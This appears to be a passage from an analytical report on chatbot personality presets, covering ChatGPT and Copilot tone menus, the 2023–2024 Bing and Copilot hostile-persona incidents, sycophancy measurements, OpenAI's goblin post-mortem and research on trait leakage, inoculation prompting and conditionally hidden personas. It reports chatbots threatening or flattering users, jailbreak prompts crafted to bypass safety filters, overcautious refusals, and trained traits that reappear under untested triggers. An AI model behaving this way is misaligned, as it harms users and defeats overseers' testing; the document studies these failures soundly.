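On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It recalled that some subscribers had asked for more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to other models, and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style. OpenAI said their feedback had "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that users could now choose a base style such as Friendly and adjust warmth and enthusiasm. It said it was retiring GPT-4o now because these improvements were in place and only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the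 model each day.

OpenAI's retirement notice ties presets to a decision about a model more directly than any other statement does. eWeek's *OpenAI to Retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, and o4-Mini in ChatGPT* interpreted the notice as an attempt to replace model switching with preference settings. That could let OpenAI stop maintaining old models and still keep the customers who liked them.

The usage figure isn't decisive, partly because OpenAI didn't specify which users it was counting. GPT-4o had returned only for subscribers, so if the 0.1 per cent referred to all users, the share among people who could select the model was higher. The group could also be large, because 0.1 per cent of 800 million weekly users would be 800,000 people, although the number of daily users must be smaller. A low share shows that few people still chose GPT-4o, but not that those who stopped using it were satisfied with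 Friendly.

Sycophancy doesn't appear in the notice. The omission is defensible, because OpenAI had withdrawn the worst version of GPT-4o in April 2025 and was now retiring a different one. But a reader would learn that people loved the model for its warmth, and that warmth was now adjustable, without learning that the same model line had produced the company's best-known persona failure.

### One adaptable assistant or several personas

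Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, gave the fullest defence of ChatGPT's menu in *Moving beyond one-size-fits-all*. She published the essay in November 2025, when the menu grew to eight options. She wrote that one default couldn't meet the needs of more than 800 million users. Some wanted very direct, neutral answers, and others wanted empathy and conversation.

She added that most people need both, according to OpenAI's research, but don't want "different personas or split personalities". They want a single assistant that is more empathetic about health or relationships and more direct when they are searching or writing advertising copy. A preset doesn't provide this by itself, since it stays on for every conversation until the user changes it. Someone who wanted Friendly for a worrying diagnosis and Efficient for a product description would have to change the setting in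 between.

The argument still holds if a preset only changes the starting point from which the assistant adapts, as ChatGPT's presets are supposed to. But then most of the benefit comes from a model that judges the situation well, and the menu is a modest correction for people whose tastes are fairly far from average. Simo acknowledged that eight personalities don't cover human diversity. Like Jang, she defended the short list by saying that many people prefer simple, guided choices to a large number of settings.

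Simo's essay is also more candid than most announcements about where customisation should stop. She wrote that if she could edit her husband's traits, she might be tempted to make him always agree with her, but that this would be a bad idea. She said good companions challenge people as well as adapt to them, so OpenAI had to weigh what users asked for in the moment against what they would want over time. Its staff were still debating where to draw the line. She also mentioned that some people might become attached to a model at the expense of their relationships or well-being, which she called extremely rare.

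This analogy undercuts any claim that a persona must be good for a user because the user chose it, but it gives less indication of what OpenAI will refuse to offer. Two comments under the essay suggest that deciding what to refuse will be hard. One reader, who thinks of ChatGPT as something like a friend, hoped the company would favour adult autonomy over paternalism. Another wanted consistency from tools and pushback from people.

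In 2024 Microsoft removed the Precise, Balanced and Creative buttons from the consumer version of Copilot, the successor to Bing Chat, and went back to a single option. In a thread on Microsoft's community forum, *Disaapearance of More Precise and More Creative Options*, a user who relied on Precise for mathematics and physics asked whether the change was a bug or a way to sell subscriptions, and complained that Microsoft had published no notice. Another customer replied that, according to Microsoft support, the company had removed the selector to limit the "cognitive overhead" of choosing a model and wanted Copilot to choose the right one.

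This explanation comes from a customer relaying what a support agent said, which is much weaker evidence than a signed statement by the people who made the decision. It is plausible, though, because the buttons did switch between models. If it is correct, users had been choosing a model when the software should have done that for them.

Some customers in the thread thought the old selector had worked better. One, who paid for Copilot, reported getting only creative answers when they wanted precise ones. The customer who had contacted support recommended typing the name of the old style into the request, which still requires the user to choose a style but is less convenient. A third still had the Precise option on a work account. These few complaints aren't enough to judge how well Copilot chooses a style, but they illustrate that users without a selector lose a way to overrule the software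 when it guesses wrong.

Microsoft ended Copilot's Real Talk style in a similar move back to one assistant. When the style launched in October 2025, it already differed little from ordinary Copilot. Microsoft described Copilot as a whole as "empathetic and supportive, not sycophantic", and said it would sometimes push back. Real Talk would also challenge assumptions, while adapting to the user's "vibe". Microsoft had sounded warier of such adaptation in February 2023, when it cited the model's tendency to reflect the user's tone as one cause of Bing's strange behaviour.

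In the statement that Windows Latest published after the shutdown, Microsoft said it would build what it had learned from Real Talk into Copilot more broadly instead of maintaining a separate feature. It said it had learned about what people want when they are looking for "more than simple validation from AI". It is a little surprising that Microsoft needed a separate style to learn this if Copilot in general was meant to push back. Microsoft didn't list the lessons, so users can't check whether it has built them into Copilot.

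Microsoft's claim that Real Talk "was always an experiment" is also hard to assess. The October announcement didn't call it an experiment, whereas OpenAI had labelled its first presets a preview. Microsoft may well have seen Real Talk as a trial internally, but the people who came to depend on it had less reason to. Microsoft archived their conversations and stopped them from starting new ones.

A short withdrawal notice can be accurate but leave out the most interesting reason. When OpenAI removed Nerdy on 17 March 2026, it told users that it wanted "to simplify options and improve response quality", and moved them to the default. Six weeks later, it published a much fuller account that connected the preset to a habit that had spread beyond it. Microsoft has published nothing comparable about the tone selector or Real Talk, so its brief explanations may be complete or may also leave out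 important reasons.

### Taste, stability, retention and responsibility

Nearly every statement supports the view that one purpose of presets was to suit users' tastes. OpenAI said it chose the options in the November 2025 menu to match the most common uses of ChatGPT and how people already steered it. When it added adjustable characteristics in December, OpenAI told users what they could change and where, in a post quoted by Engadget. It gave no reason in the quoted text, presumably because it thought people who wanted fewer emoji wouldn't need one.

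Developers said much less to support the idea that presets keep a personality stable. The clearest passage is in Simo's essay, which acknowledged that a personality defined by the user had sometimes "drifted as the conversation went on" and promised that GPT-5.1 would keep to custom instructions over multiple turns. But users write those instructions themselves, and the improvement comes from a model that follows instructions better. Presets might benefit for the same reason, but Simo didn't say that they would, or that choosing one makes a conversation steadier.

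OpenAI promises even less about personality shifts between model releases. In *What to expect when models change*, it offers personality settings as a way to shape the experience "even as underlying models evolve", and acknowledges that losing a familiar style can be upsetting. But it warns that tone or style may change, and for continuity it relies mainly on earlier conversations and background information that carry over to the new model. Neither OpenAI nor Microsoft claims in these statements that selectable presets would have prevented the Sydney conversations or the flattering update.

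Companies rarely advertise retention (keeping customers and keeping them active) as a purpose. The GPT-4o notice comes closest, because it presents warmth controls to people who had threatened to leave over a lost model. In the post that introduced Real Talk, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, wrote that the company was "not chasing engagement or optimizing for screen time". But Windows Latest recalled Microsoft explaining that Real Talk was meant to make conversations more human-like and improve engagement. That wording is the outlet's paraphrase, and "engagement" may have meant livelier conversation rather than more hours of use. It is reasonable to infer a retention motive for both companies, since it would be odd for a business to have none, but the texts don't prove it.

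Companies leave users to adjust a default they dislike, but no statement tells users that they are responsible for how a preset behaves. When OpenAI made ChatGPT's default persona more conversational in January 2026, it reminded users in the entry announcing the change that they could still choose another style or tune the characteristics. That is ordinary good service for someone who finds the default too chatty, but it wouldn't fix a real fault.

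The language closest to shifting responsibility to users is in OpenAI's retirement notice for GPT-4o, which described its plans for a version for over-18s as "treating adults like adults" and expanding their choice and freedom. People usually expect adults to answer for what they freely choose, so a company that talks this way could later say that a user got the persona they asked for. But OpenAI said this freedom would exist "within appropriate safeguards", and OpenAI decides what those are.

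## Whether failures became rarer once users could choose

Presets could have made persona failures rarer, even though neither OpenAI nor Microsoft promised that they would. Comparing a product before and after it got a menu is biased in the menu's favour, because both companies added one after an unusually bad episode, and an ordinary month would have looked like an improvement whatever they did. The number of alarming screenshots online also depends on how many people use a product and how closely journalists are watching it. Developers usually make several changes at once, so a drop in failures might not be due to the menu.

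### Bing in March 2023

Microsoft changed Bing Chat repeatedly in the two weeks before everyone had the tone selector:

- 17 February: Microsoft's first caps on chat length take effect.
- 21 February: the company raises them to 6 turns per session and 60 per day and, in the same post, Microsoft's *The new Bing and Edge*, announces that it will test a choice of tones.
- 28 February: version 96 of the chatbot goes fully into production.
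- 1 March: 90 per cent of users have the selector.
- The same week: Microsoft adds a turn counter, changes the behaviour that had made replies seem defensive, and raises the session cap to 8, as Neowin reported.

Parakhin, who ran Bing, credited version 96 with far fewer unexplained refusals and fewer hallucinations (false statements presented as fact). According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Bing Chat AI v96 Live* (2023), Microsoft had meant to release that version on 23 February. If it had, most users would have spent several days with the new version before getting the selector, and the effects of the two would have been easier to separate.

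The caps on session length alone could explain why nobody reported another conversation like Roose's that week, since no session could get as long as the ones Microsoft had blamed for Sydney's behavior.

A reporter's small test for Gizmodo's *‘Dance, Bing, Dance’* suggests the same. Asked for an opinion on bears, Precise replied that it had no personal opinions, while Balanced and Creative called bears fascinating. Creative and Precise both declined to write an essay promoting a racist conspiracy theory. When the reporter asked Bing whether it was having an existential crisis, it closed the thread. The modes changed how opinionated Bing sounded, but Microsoft still relied on ending the conversation when the subject that had caused trouble in February came up.

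Microsoft had a way to measure the selector's effect separately from that of its other changes. In a post reproduced in MSPoweruser's *Microsoft*, Parakhin described the 10 per cent of users without the selector as a "control group" who should start seeing it that day. The caps and version 96 presumably applied to both groups, so any difference in failures between the groups would have come from the selector. The groups were probably comparable, because Parakhin said in June, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Microsoft* (2023), that Bing always picked the first users of a new feature at random to avoid bias.

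No result from that control group appears to be public. A result might not have shown whether the selector reduced failures, because the comparison was short and the failures were rare. If one conversation in 10,000 went badly wrong without the selector, and half as many with it, a control group of 10 per cent would need roughly a quarter of a million conversations to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The team had also been trying several versions of the selector in the preceding days, as Parakhin told users in a post quoted by Search Engine Roundtable. And since each mode had its own model and prompt, a drop in failures could have come from better models rather than from letting users choose.

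In April, Microsoft's Parakhin said a new change had cut the worst category of unexplained endings by more than a factor of three. In these endings, Bing refused to continue a conversation for no obvious reason. He posted a chart but did not name the category, according to Search Engine Roundtable. The figure isn't split by mode, and it measures overcaution, which is nearly the opposite of Sydney's behavior. It still shows that Microsoft was counting at least one kind of failure and could reduce it without asking users to choose anything.

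### Copilot a year later

Bing Chat had become Copilot by February 2024, and users could still choose among the three modes. Davalos and Bass (2024) reported in *Chatbots keep going rogue, as Microsoft probes AI-powered Copilot* that Copilot had told a user who said they had post-traumatic stress disorder that it didn't care whether they lived or died. It accused another user of lying and told them not to contact it again. When Colin Fraser, a data scientist, asked it a question about suicide, the reply was encouraging at first but then suggested he might have nothing to live for.

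In a second group of incidents, users addressed Copilot as if it were an all-powerful being, and it played the part and demanded obedience. IBTimes UK's *Users Report Terrifying Responses from Microsoft's Copilot, Raising Alarm Bells* quoted it calling one user a slave, but when the outlet's reporter tried the same prompt, Copilot responded only as a friendly assistant. Microsoft may have blocked the prompt by then, or the replies may have varied between attempts.

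Microsoft said it had strengthened its safety filters. It also said the behaviour was limited to a few prompts that people had "intentionally crafted to bypass our safety systems", and that nobody using Copilot as intended would see it. Fraser denied doing anything sneaky. Gizmodo's *Microsoft’s Copilot AI Calls Itself the Joker and Suggests a User Self-Harm*, which drew on a reading of his whole conversation, found some support for both accounts. Fraser had at one point sent more than two dozen questions in a single message, apparently to confuse the model. But Copilot had been erratic from the beginning. It failed to follow a simple formatting request in all six of its replies, and taunted him about it.

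The distinction between the two groups matters because asking a chatbot to play a tyrant is very different from asking it to respect a health condition. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot AI Exploit Causes Threatening and Manipulative Responses* (2024), an entry in a database of AI incidents, blurs this distinction. Its summary, labeled "AI generated," attributes the whole incident to malicious manipulation, including the aggressive replies to people with post-traumatic stress disorder. That is close to Microsoft's account, and Fraser's conversation doesn't fully support it.

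The most informative test is in Digital Trends' *‘Take this as a threat’*, whose reporter tried variations on one prompt at least 20 times. The prompt mentioned a medical condition and asked Copilot to leave out something it usually included in its replies. If Copilot complied, it ended the conversation and asked for a new topic. If it included the thing anyway, the rest of the reply became apologetic or, in the worst cases, threatening. Similar requests about punctuation caused no problems.

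A plausible explanation is that a model's own earlier words shape what it writes next. Once the reply contained what the user had said would cause harm, the model had to continue from there. An apology would fit, but so would the words of a character who had done it on purpose. If so, the persona could fail within a single reply, and limiting the number of turns would not have prevented it.

The reporter was using Creative mode, which by his account is more informal and often uses the forbidden item, so the preset may have made the first slip more likely. Inc.'s *Microsoft's Copilot Offers Bizarre, Bullying Responses* (2024) also reported that the all-powerful persona appeared in Creative mode. These reports are suggestive, but people looking for strange replies would naturally pick the mode with the liveliest name, and Digital Trends didn't report trying the same prompt in the other two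 modes.

Comparing each mode's share of failures with its share of use would be more convincing. Search Engine Roundtable's *Bing Chat / Microsoft Copilot Mode Usage* (2023) reports Parakhin's estimate that Balanced, the default, had 60 to 70 per cent of use and the other modes about 15 per cent each. If Creative were no riskier than the rest, it should have produced about one failure in seven. Microsoft would have known which mode each failing conversation used, but its statement did not mention modes.

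Copilot still produced a hostile persona after a year of selectable tones, so presets had not eliminated such failures. We can't tell from these incidents whether the failure rate had fallen. Digital Trends' reporter found Copilot much harder to provoke than Bing Chat had been in 2023, and attributed this to more guardrails. Microsoft had also moved to a newer model, GPT-4 Turbo. It was promoting Copilot far more widely too, so the number of incidents could have risen even if each conversation had become safer.

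### From GPT-4o to GPT-5

OpenAI published much better measurements when it replaced GPT-4o in August 2025. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a report on the model's safety tests, gives figures for the fall in sycophancy that the launch post announced. On a fixed set of messages designed to resemble real use and invite a bad answer, GPT-4o scored 0.145 (lower is better). Its direct successor, gpt-5-main, scored 0.052, and the slower reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, scored 0.040.

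OpenAI also measured sycophancy in real use by examining a random sample of replies from early A/B tests, which give different users different versions. Sycophancy was 69 per cent less common with gpt-5-main than with GPT-4o among free users, and 75 per cent less common among paying users. This is stronger evidence than the fixed test because it covers what users asked in practice.

None of these figures is evidence that the presets made failures rarer. They compare one model with another, and OpenAI published them on the day it announced the presets, before users' choice of Listener or Cynic could have affected the results. OpenAI attributes the improvement to post-training, in which it used a sycophancy score as a reward signal. The baseline was the most recent GPT-4o, not the version OpenAI had withdrawn in April, so the training improved on the model's ordinary behaviour.

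The drop may be smaller than it appears. A model trained on a sycophancy score may learn whatever raises the score, such as avoiding obvious compliments while still agreeing too readily. If the later tests miss the same behavior, they will overstate the improvement. Even if the training worked less well than the tests suggest, that is not evidence that the presets helped more.

Looking back on the April failure, OpenAI wrote that system prompts are easy to modify but have "a more limited impact on model outputs" than post-training. The same would apply to a preset that consists of prompt text.

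ChatGPT already had four presets when OpenAI made its next big change to the default model, then GPT-5 Instant, on 3 October 2025. OpenAI updated the model after working with more than 170 mental health experts on conversations that involve distress, and reported 65 to 80 per cent fewer replies that fell short of its standards. The update changed the model and left the four presets as they were, so users benefited even if they had never opened the settings.

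### Swearing and flattery in 2026

By the summer of 2026, ChatGPT users could choose a preset and adjust warmth and enthusiasm separately, but its tone still surprised some of them. TechRadar's *ChatGPT has started dropping unexpected f-bombs* describes a journalist's casual chat with ChatGPT about a television series. ChatGPT swore first, to condemn a character's behaviour, when the journalist had used only milder expressions. Colleagues had noticed the same thing, and a quick search found two Reddit threads about it.

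The journalist attributed the swearing to OpenAI's update of its *Model Spec* that week, as Вильтовский's *ChatGPT начал ругаться матом* summarised for Russian readers. Under the document, ChatGPT avoids profanity by default, but the context can override this even if the user never asks for swearing. The update can't fully explain the change, because under the 2025 version a request for a realistic pirate could already imply some swearing. Hi-News.ru's *ChatGPT внезапно начал материться. Что с ним произошло?* (2026) noted that the complaints coincided with free users' move to a new model, GPT-5.6 Luna, but that OpenAI had not confirmed a connection.

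The users whom Вильтовский quoted disagree about why ChatGPT swore. One said it answered in the style they used themselves. Another ruled out imitation because they had never sworn at it. Both could be right about their own chats, and neither mentioned a preset. If the new model was responsible, this was a release shift, and the presets could be tested by checking whether people who had selected Professional also encountered the swearing. Nobody seems to have published that comparison. It is also unclear whether the swearing counts as a persona failure, since OpenAI may have wanted a more conversational assistant and misjudged how some users would take it.

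A separate finding about swearing is easy to confuse with this one. Vals, a company that tests AI models, found that newer models swear when they get stuck on a task. TechSpot's *Newer AI models are swearing more, and it usually means they're failing* (2026) quotes the writer of the Vals report as saying they swear "mostly to themselves". The finding concerns how models work through difficult tasks and has little to do with the tone they take with users.

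Complaints about flattery also continued. For TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’*, published in September 2026, a journalist tried five ways to make ChatGPT flatter and agree with her. Users told her that recent versions felt less relentlessly agreeable than GPT-4o, but Reddit users were divided on whether sycophancy had declined or only become harder to spot. A trial like this can show that a determined user still gets flattery. Five attempts by one person can't show how often this happens, or whether it has become rarer since 2025 unless somebody made the same attempts then.

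Most of these complaints may come from people using the default personality, in which case they are weak evidence of how Candid or Efficient behaves. Komando wrote in October 2026 that most people had never opened ChatGPT's tone settings, though she gave no figure. A preset was, however, a source of the best-documented oddity of the period, the creature metaphors that users noticed after GPT-5.1.

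### A test that could isolate the preset

A good experiment would assign presets to people at random. People who pick the Cynical preset probably ask different questions and tolerate ruder answers than people who stay with the default, so comparing the two groups directly would not separate the effect of the preset from differences between the users. Everyone would use the same version of the same model, with memory and custom instructions turned off and no automatic switching to another model.

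*Mind the Style* (2026), an experiment on how a chatbot's communication style affects its users, had a control condition with plain written directions. This helps show whether a chatbot helps people find their way, but testing a preset requires a control group that talks to the same assistant with its default persona. A third group could talk to the assistant after it is given an instruction of similar length with no personality in it, to test whether any effect comes from the preset's personality or just from the extra text.

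Conversations would have to be long, since drift may not appear in the first few turns. They should also be live. Replaying a fixed list of user messages is cheaper, but real users respond to tone, and they may confess something after a warm answer that they would have kept to themselves after a curt one. A double-blind comparison of GPT-4o and GPT-5 by Surge AI gives a sense of the effort: 490 paid evaluators spent 750 hours on 850 conversations. That sample is large enough to learn which personality people prefer but too small to measure rare failures, because even if none of the 850 conversations contained a failure, the true rate could still be about one in 280.

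Researchers would have to define failure in advance, then report the number of failures and conversations for each preset. Hiding the preset from the people who grade the transcripts is hard because the tone of a preset such as Cynical gives it away. Concrete criteria would help, such as whether the assistant insulted the user, endorsed a false belief or ignored a direct request.

The rarer a failure is, the more conversations a study needs. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that a preset halves a failure rate of one in 100, researchers need nearly 5,000 conversations in each group. If the rate is one in 10,000, they need nearly half a million. Researchers could collect the smaller sample from paid volunteers, but only a company with a large product could collect the larger one.

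In 2023, Microsoft gave some users the menu and withheld it from others. Whether offering a choice makes the whole product safer is a separate question, which this kind of comparison can test. The effect could be very small. If one conversation in ten used a preset, and the preset halved the failures in those conversations, total failures would fall by only 5 per cent. If one conversation in 10,000 failed without the menu, detecting that drop would take about 60 million conversations in each group.

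Developers already have the tools for this work. Microsoft advises teams building generative AI products to release features gradually, so that they can fix problems while few people are exposed, and to repeat experiments as they improve a feature. Random assignment would still need limits, because a company shouldn't give a sarcastic assistant to someone in distress to get a cleaner comparison. Researchers could use simulated users for those conversations and limit the live trial to consenting adults.

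## How ChatGPT's Nerdy preset changed the default model

A personality preset can affect people who never select it. ChatGPT's Nerdy preset caused the default model to mention goblins, as OpenAI explained in its post-mortem of 29 April 2026. This was a mild failure that was unlikely to harm many people, but OpenAI had to change its training, withdraw the preset and add a corrective instruction. The post-mortem gives an unusually full account of how a trait can spread from one persona to others.

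### Counting goblins

After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar. The company checked the model for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen it mention goblins and gremlins a few times asked colleagues to include those words. They found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175 per cent since the launch and its use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent. This didn't seem especially alarming at the time. OpenAI gave no underlying counts, so even "goblin" may still have been very rare.

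The habit probably existed before Nerdy. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*, published the same week as the post-mortem, reports that some users had noticed the creatures for at least a year, which would be months before OpenAI launched its first presets. OpenAI also acknowledges that the pattern may have started before GPT-5.1.

With GPT-5.4, in March 2026, the creatures became hard to ignore, and some users complained of goblins in "almost every conversation". This time OpenAI found where they were concentrated. Nerdy produced only 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of all mentions of "goblin". The other 97.5 per cent of responses contained the remaining 33.3 per cent of mentions, so the ratio between the two rates is:

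(66.7 ÷ 2.5) ÷ (33.3 ÷ 97.5) ≈ 26.7 ÷ 0.342 ≈ 78

Per response, ChatGPT mentioned goblins about 78 times as often with the Nerdy preset as without it. But a third of all goblin mentions were in responses that didn't use the preset.

A chart OpenAI published with the post compares goblin mentions in GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 under each preset. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, mentions rose by 3,881 per cent under Nerdy, 737 per cent under Quirky, 265 per cent under Friendly and 64 per cent under Default, and fell under Efficient and Professional. If mentions outside Nerdy grew about as fast as under Default, GPT-5.2's Nerdy answers mentioned goblins only about three times as often as its other answers (78 × 1.64 ÷ 39.81 ≈ 3.2).

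Nerdy's prompt could plausibly explain a factor of three. It told the model to be "an unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor", to enjoy the strangeness of the world, and to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". The published parts never mention creatures, but someone writing in that voice might occasionally mention goblins. The prompt can't easily explain the jump from 3 to 78, unless OpenAI rewrote it in between. Training is the likelier cause, and OpenAI investigated it next.

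### How the habit left its preset

OpenAI's explanation has four steps:

1. Under the Nerdy prompt, a reward signal gave higher scores to answers in the preset's style.
2. Some high-scoring answers contained goblins, so training made goblins more likely along with playfulness in general.
3. Because the presets share weights, goblins also became more likely without the Nerdy prompt.
4. OpenAI reused answers written by its models as examples for later training. A newer model could then pick up the habit by imitation, with no Nerdy prompt or reward involved.

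The evidence for the second step comes from an audit in which OpenAI used Codex to compare answers from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same tasks that didn't. The Nerdy reward tended to score the creature answers higher in 76.2 per cent of the datasets. That figure shows how widespread the tendency was but not how strong it was. OpenAI also didn't give the number of datasets, so the percentage could represent 16 of 21 or 762 of 1,000.

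Why the reward favoured creatures remains unexplained. One guess in the forum post *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, made before OpenAI published its account, was that a couple of human raters had really liked goblins and training had exaggerated their taste. OpenAI confirmed that a reward was responsible but did not say whose taste it reflected. The taste may not have been a person's, since developers also use language models as judges.

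A judge model's preferences can pass to the model it scores even when they aren't visible in the answers. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) gave a judge model a favourite animal and had it score lists of invented syllables or numbers written by another model. The second model never saw the animal's name, but in 17 of 46 valid set-ups its own preferences moved measurably towards that animal. The shifts were small, and in several set-ups the animal it named when asked hardly changed. OpenAI's reward could spread a preference for goblins far more easily, because the answers it scored mentioned them.

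For the third step, OpenAI tracked mentions of goblins and gremlins during training, both with and without the Nerdy prompt, and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion. To use invented numbers, if mentions under Nerdy grew tenfold, from 1 in 100 answers to 10 in 100, mentions without the prompt might have grown from 1 in 10,000 to nearly 10 in 10,000. The habit could therefore grow almost as fast in relative terms outside the preset and still look negligible there.

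This might happen because the odds of each token depend exponentially on a score that the model gives it. Adding 2.3 to the score for "goblin" multiplies its odds by about ten in any context. If training raised the word's score everywhere, instead of teaching the model to use it only when it was being nerdy, we would expect equal proportional growth.

The figures from the released models fit this less well. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, mentions of goblins became 40 times as common under Nerdy but only 1.6 times as common under Default. OpenAI's post doesn't explain why the growth was nearly equal in training but so different in the released models. A new release reflects every stage of training, so another stage may have reduced the mentions in ordinary answers. I think the habit spread beyond Nerdy, but most of its growth in GPT-5.4 was confined to that preset.

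### Why GPT-5.5 had goblins without Nerdy

OpenAI retired Nerdy in March 2026, after launching GPT-5.4. If the preset's former users then saw goblins mentioned as rarely as everyone else did, total goblin mentions should have fallen by about two-thirds. OpenAI did see mentions drop in GPT-5.4 Thinking, the reasoning version of the model, and attributed this to the retirement. It also removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered examples with creature words out of its training data.

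These repairs came too late for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had begun training before it found the cause. A search of the examples the model was trained to imitate found many mentions of goblins and gremlins. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, though most mentions of frogs were appropriate. GPT-5.5 never offered Nerdy, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did when GPT-5.4's Nerdy responses were excluded. Retiring a preset stops ChatGPT from sending its instructions, but a newer model can still learn from examples that an earlier model has already written.

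Employees noticed the problem as soon as they tested GPT-5.5 in Codex. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki asked the model to draw a unicorn in text characters and got something that looked more like a goblin. OpenAI then told the model in Codex's prompt not to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". Gizmodo noted that the instruction appeared twice in the prompt, which became public when OpenAI posted it on the code-sharing site GitHub. OpenAI had to fix the reward, the data and the prompt separately, and only the prompt fix could help a model it had already trained.

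### When a trait stays behind its prompt

A trait trained under one preset can spread beyond it, as OpenAI found, but in experiments on smaller models, whether it does depends on how the developer trains the model. The trait is more likely to stay within its preset if the training prompt describes it or sets up a persona unlike the default, and if the default persona hasn't already acquired it.

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) report the closest experiment to the goblin episode. They trained small open models on answers containing "goblin", using one system prompt per training run, then counted how often the word appeared under that prompt and under others. When the training prompt was the opening sentence of Nerdy's own instructions, the goblin rate was about 62 percentage points higher under that sentence than the average under other prompts, so the habit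 stayed almost entirely with the nerdy persona.

Other conditions gave very different results:

| Training | Goblins under the training prompt | Goblins under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct persona prompts | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| Goblin training with no system prompt first, then distinct persona prompts | 72.8% | 68.0% |
| "You are a helpful assistant" | 56.0% | 39.4% |
| "You are a helpful assistant", plus replay of the original model's default answers | 62.7% | 4.0% |

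Zhao and colleagues suggest that a model has one default persona that influences its behaviour under every prompt. In their account, training under a generic prompt changes this shared persona, so the trait spreads to other prompts, while training under a vivid character mostly changes that character. Across 120 trained models and four kinds of behaviour, traits stayed more confined to their training prompt when the model's internal state under that prompt was further from its default state. The correlation was 0.72 for one model family and 0.59 for the other. This distance predicts which of two training prompts will let a trait spread more, but not how much a given trait will spread.

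The second row of the table is the most relevant to OpenAI's case. After the first round of training, the model mentioned goblins in 46.4 per cent of answers under other prompts. The second round used only the persona prompts but raised that figure to 68.0 per cent, whereas the same training on a fresh model had barely affected answers under other prompts. If ChatGPT's default persona already mentioned goblins occasionally before OpenAI trained Nerdy, that could help explain why the habit spread in ChatGPT but stayed contained in the laboratory. This explanation is speculative, because the experiment trained small models by imitation, whereas OpenAI used a reward, and the experiment's first round made goblins far more common than they can have been in ChatGPT.

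Inoculation prompting is meant to stop a model from showing an unwanted trait by default. Developers take training examples that contain the trait and add an instruction that asks for it, then leave the instruction out when the model is used. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained a model on Spanish answers written in capital letters, with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish." When they removed the instruction, the model answered in English but still often used capitals. They suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish less surprising, so training changes the model's general behaviour less.

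The instruction has to describe the trait. When Tan and colleagues trained a model on insecure code, a prompt that mentioned the subtle errors prevented wider misbehaviour, while a nearly identical prompt without that detail did not. In a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested four other settings, including one where a model learned to agree with users' sums. Prompts that brought out a trait more strongly before training generally contained it better, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in the cases where the measure worked. Unrelated prompts did badly. Wording also mattered, as "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond".

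By this logic, Nerdy's prompt called for playful language but not for goblins, so the playfulness should have stayed with the preset while the goblins spread more easily. Naming the creatures in the prompt during training might have contained them. But Nerdy's opening sentence confined the goblins without naming them, which does not fit this account easily. A vivid character in the prompt may partly substitute for a description of the behaviour. When Zhao and colleagues taught a model to give risky financial advice, a random code string in the prompt hardly confined the resulting misbehaviour, which appeared in 60.7 per cent of answers with the string and 49.3 per cent under other prompts. Telling the model that it was a homunculus, an artificial being from alchemy, confined the misbehaviour better, at 67.0 and 27.7 per cent.

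### When it leaks

A model can also hide the trait under its default prompt and show it under a prompt that nobody tested. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained versions of GPT-4.1 on data that included answers matching Hitler's biography, always with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". They then asked the models for their names, using the same answer format as those examples. With no system prompt, most of the models never or hardly ever answered "Hitler", while models trained without the instruction did so 31 per cent of the time. With the instruction restored, the models trained with it answered "Hitler" nearly every time.

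Other prompts also brought the persona back. "When roleplaying, be funny!" did so in up to 90 per cent of answers for some trained models and in none for others. Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" could trigger it. Users might type a request to be funny into their custom instructions, so a developer who tests only the default and the preset could miss the persona's return. One reader of *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* had asked GPT-5.5 for a wry sense of humour, and it began mentioning goblins. After the reader said they liked this, goblins appeared in every other reply.

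ChatGPT's figures follow a similar pattern, with the Quirky and Friendly presets showing the largest increases apart from Nerdy. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026), a study of two behaviours in two sizes of one model, offers a possible explanation. Prompts tended to revive a contained trait when they put the model into an internal state like the one it had been in during training, and this similarity predicted revival better than similar wording did. The evidence is only correlational, though, and OpenAI may simply have trained the playful presets with rewards that had the same flaw.

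Replacing the prompt with something no user would type has had mixed results. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), researchers tied misbehaviour to a special marker, but models still misbehaved without it. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that cheating on tests leaked less with a learned label than with other inoculation methods, but the label did worse than ordinary inoculation on a task about agreeing with users' sums. Inoculation also depends on bringing out the unwanted trait, and in *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) the prompts often failed to do this, perhaps because the models refused harmful requests.

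Mixing ordinary training examples with the special ones seems more promising. Replaying default answers cut goblins under other prompts from 39.4 to 4.0 per cent without making them rarer under the training prompt. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) found that leakage fell when researchers paired a clean 5 per cent of the training data with varied ordinary prompts. Dubiński and colleagues also reduced leakage by training a model on its own answers or on examples that included reasoning. This may partly explain why Anthropic researchers had reported 75 to 90 per cent less broad misbehaviour after using inoculation in reinforcement learning. Neither change removed the leak completely.

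### Would a dangerous trait spread in the same way?

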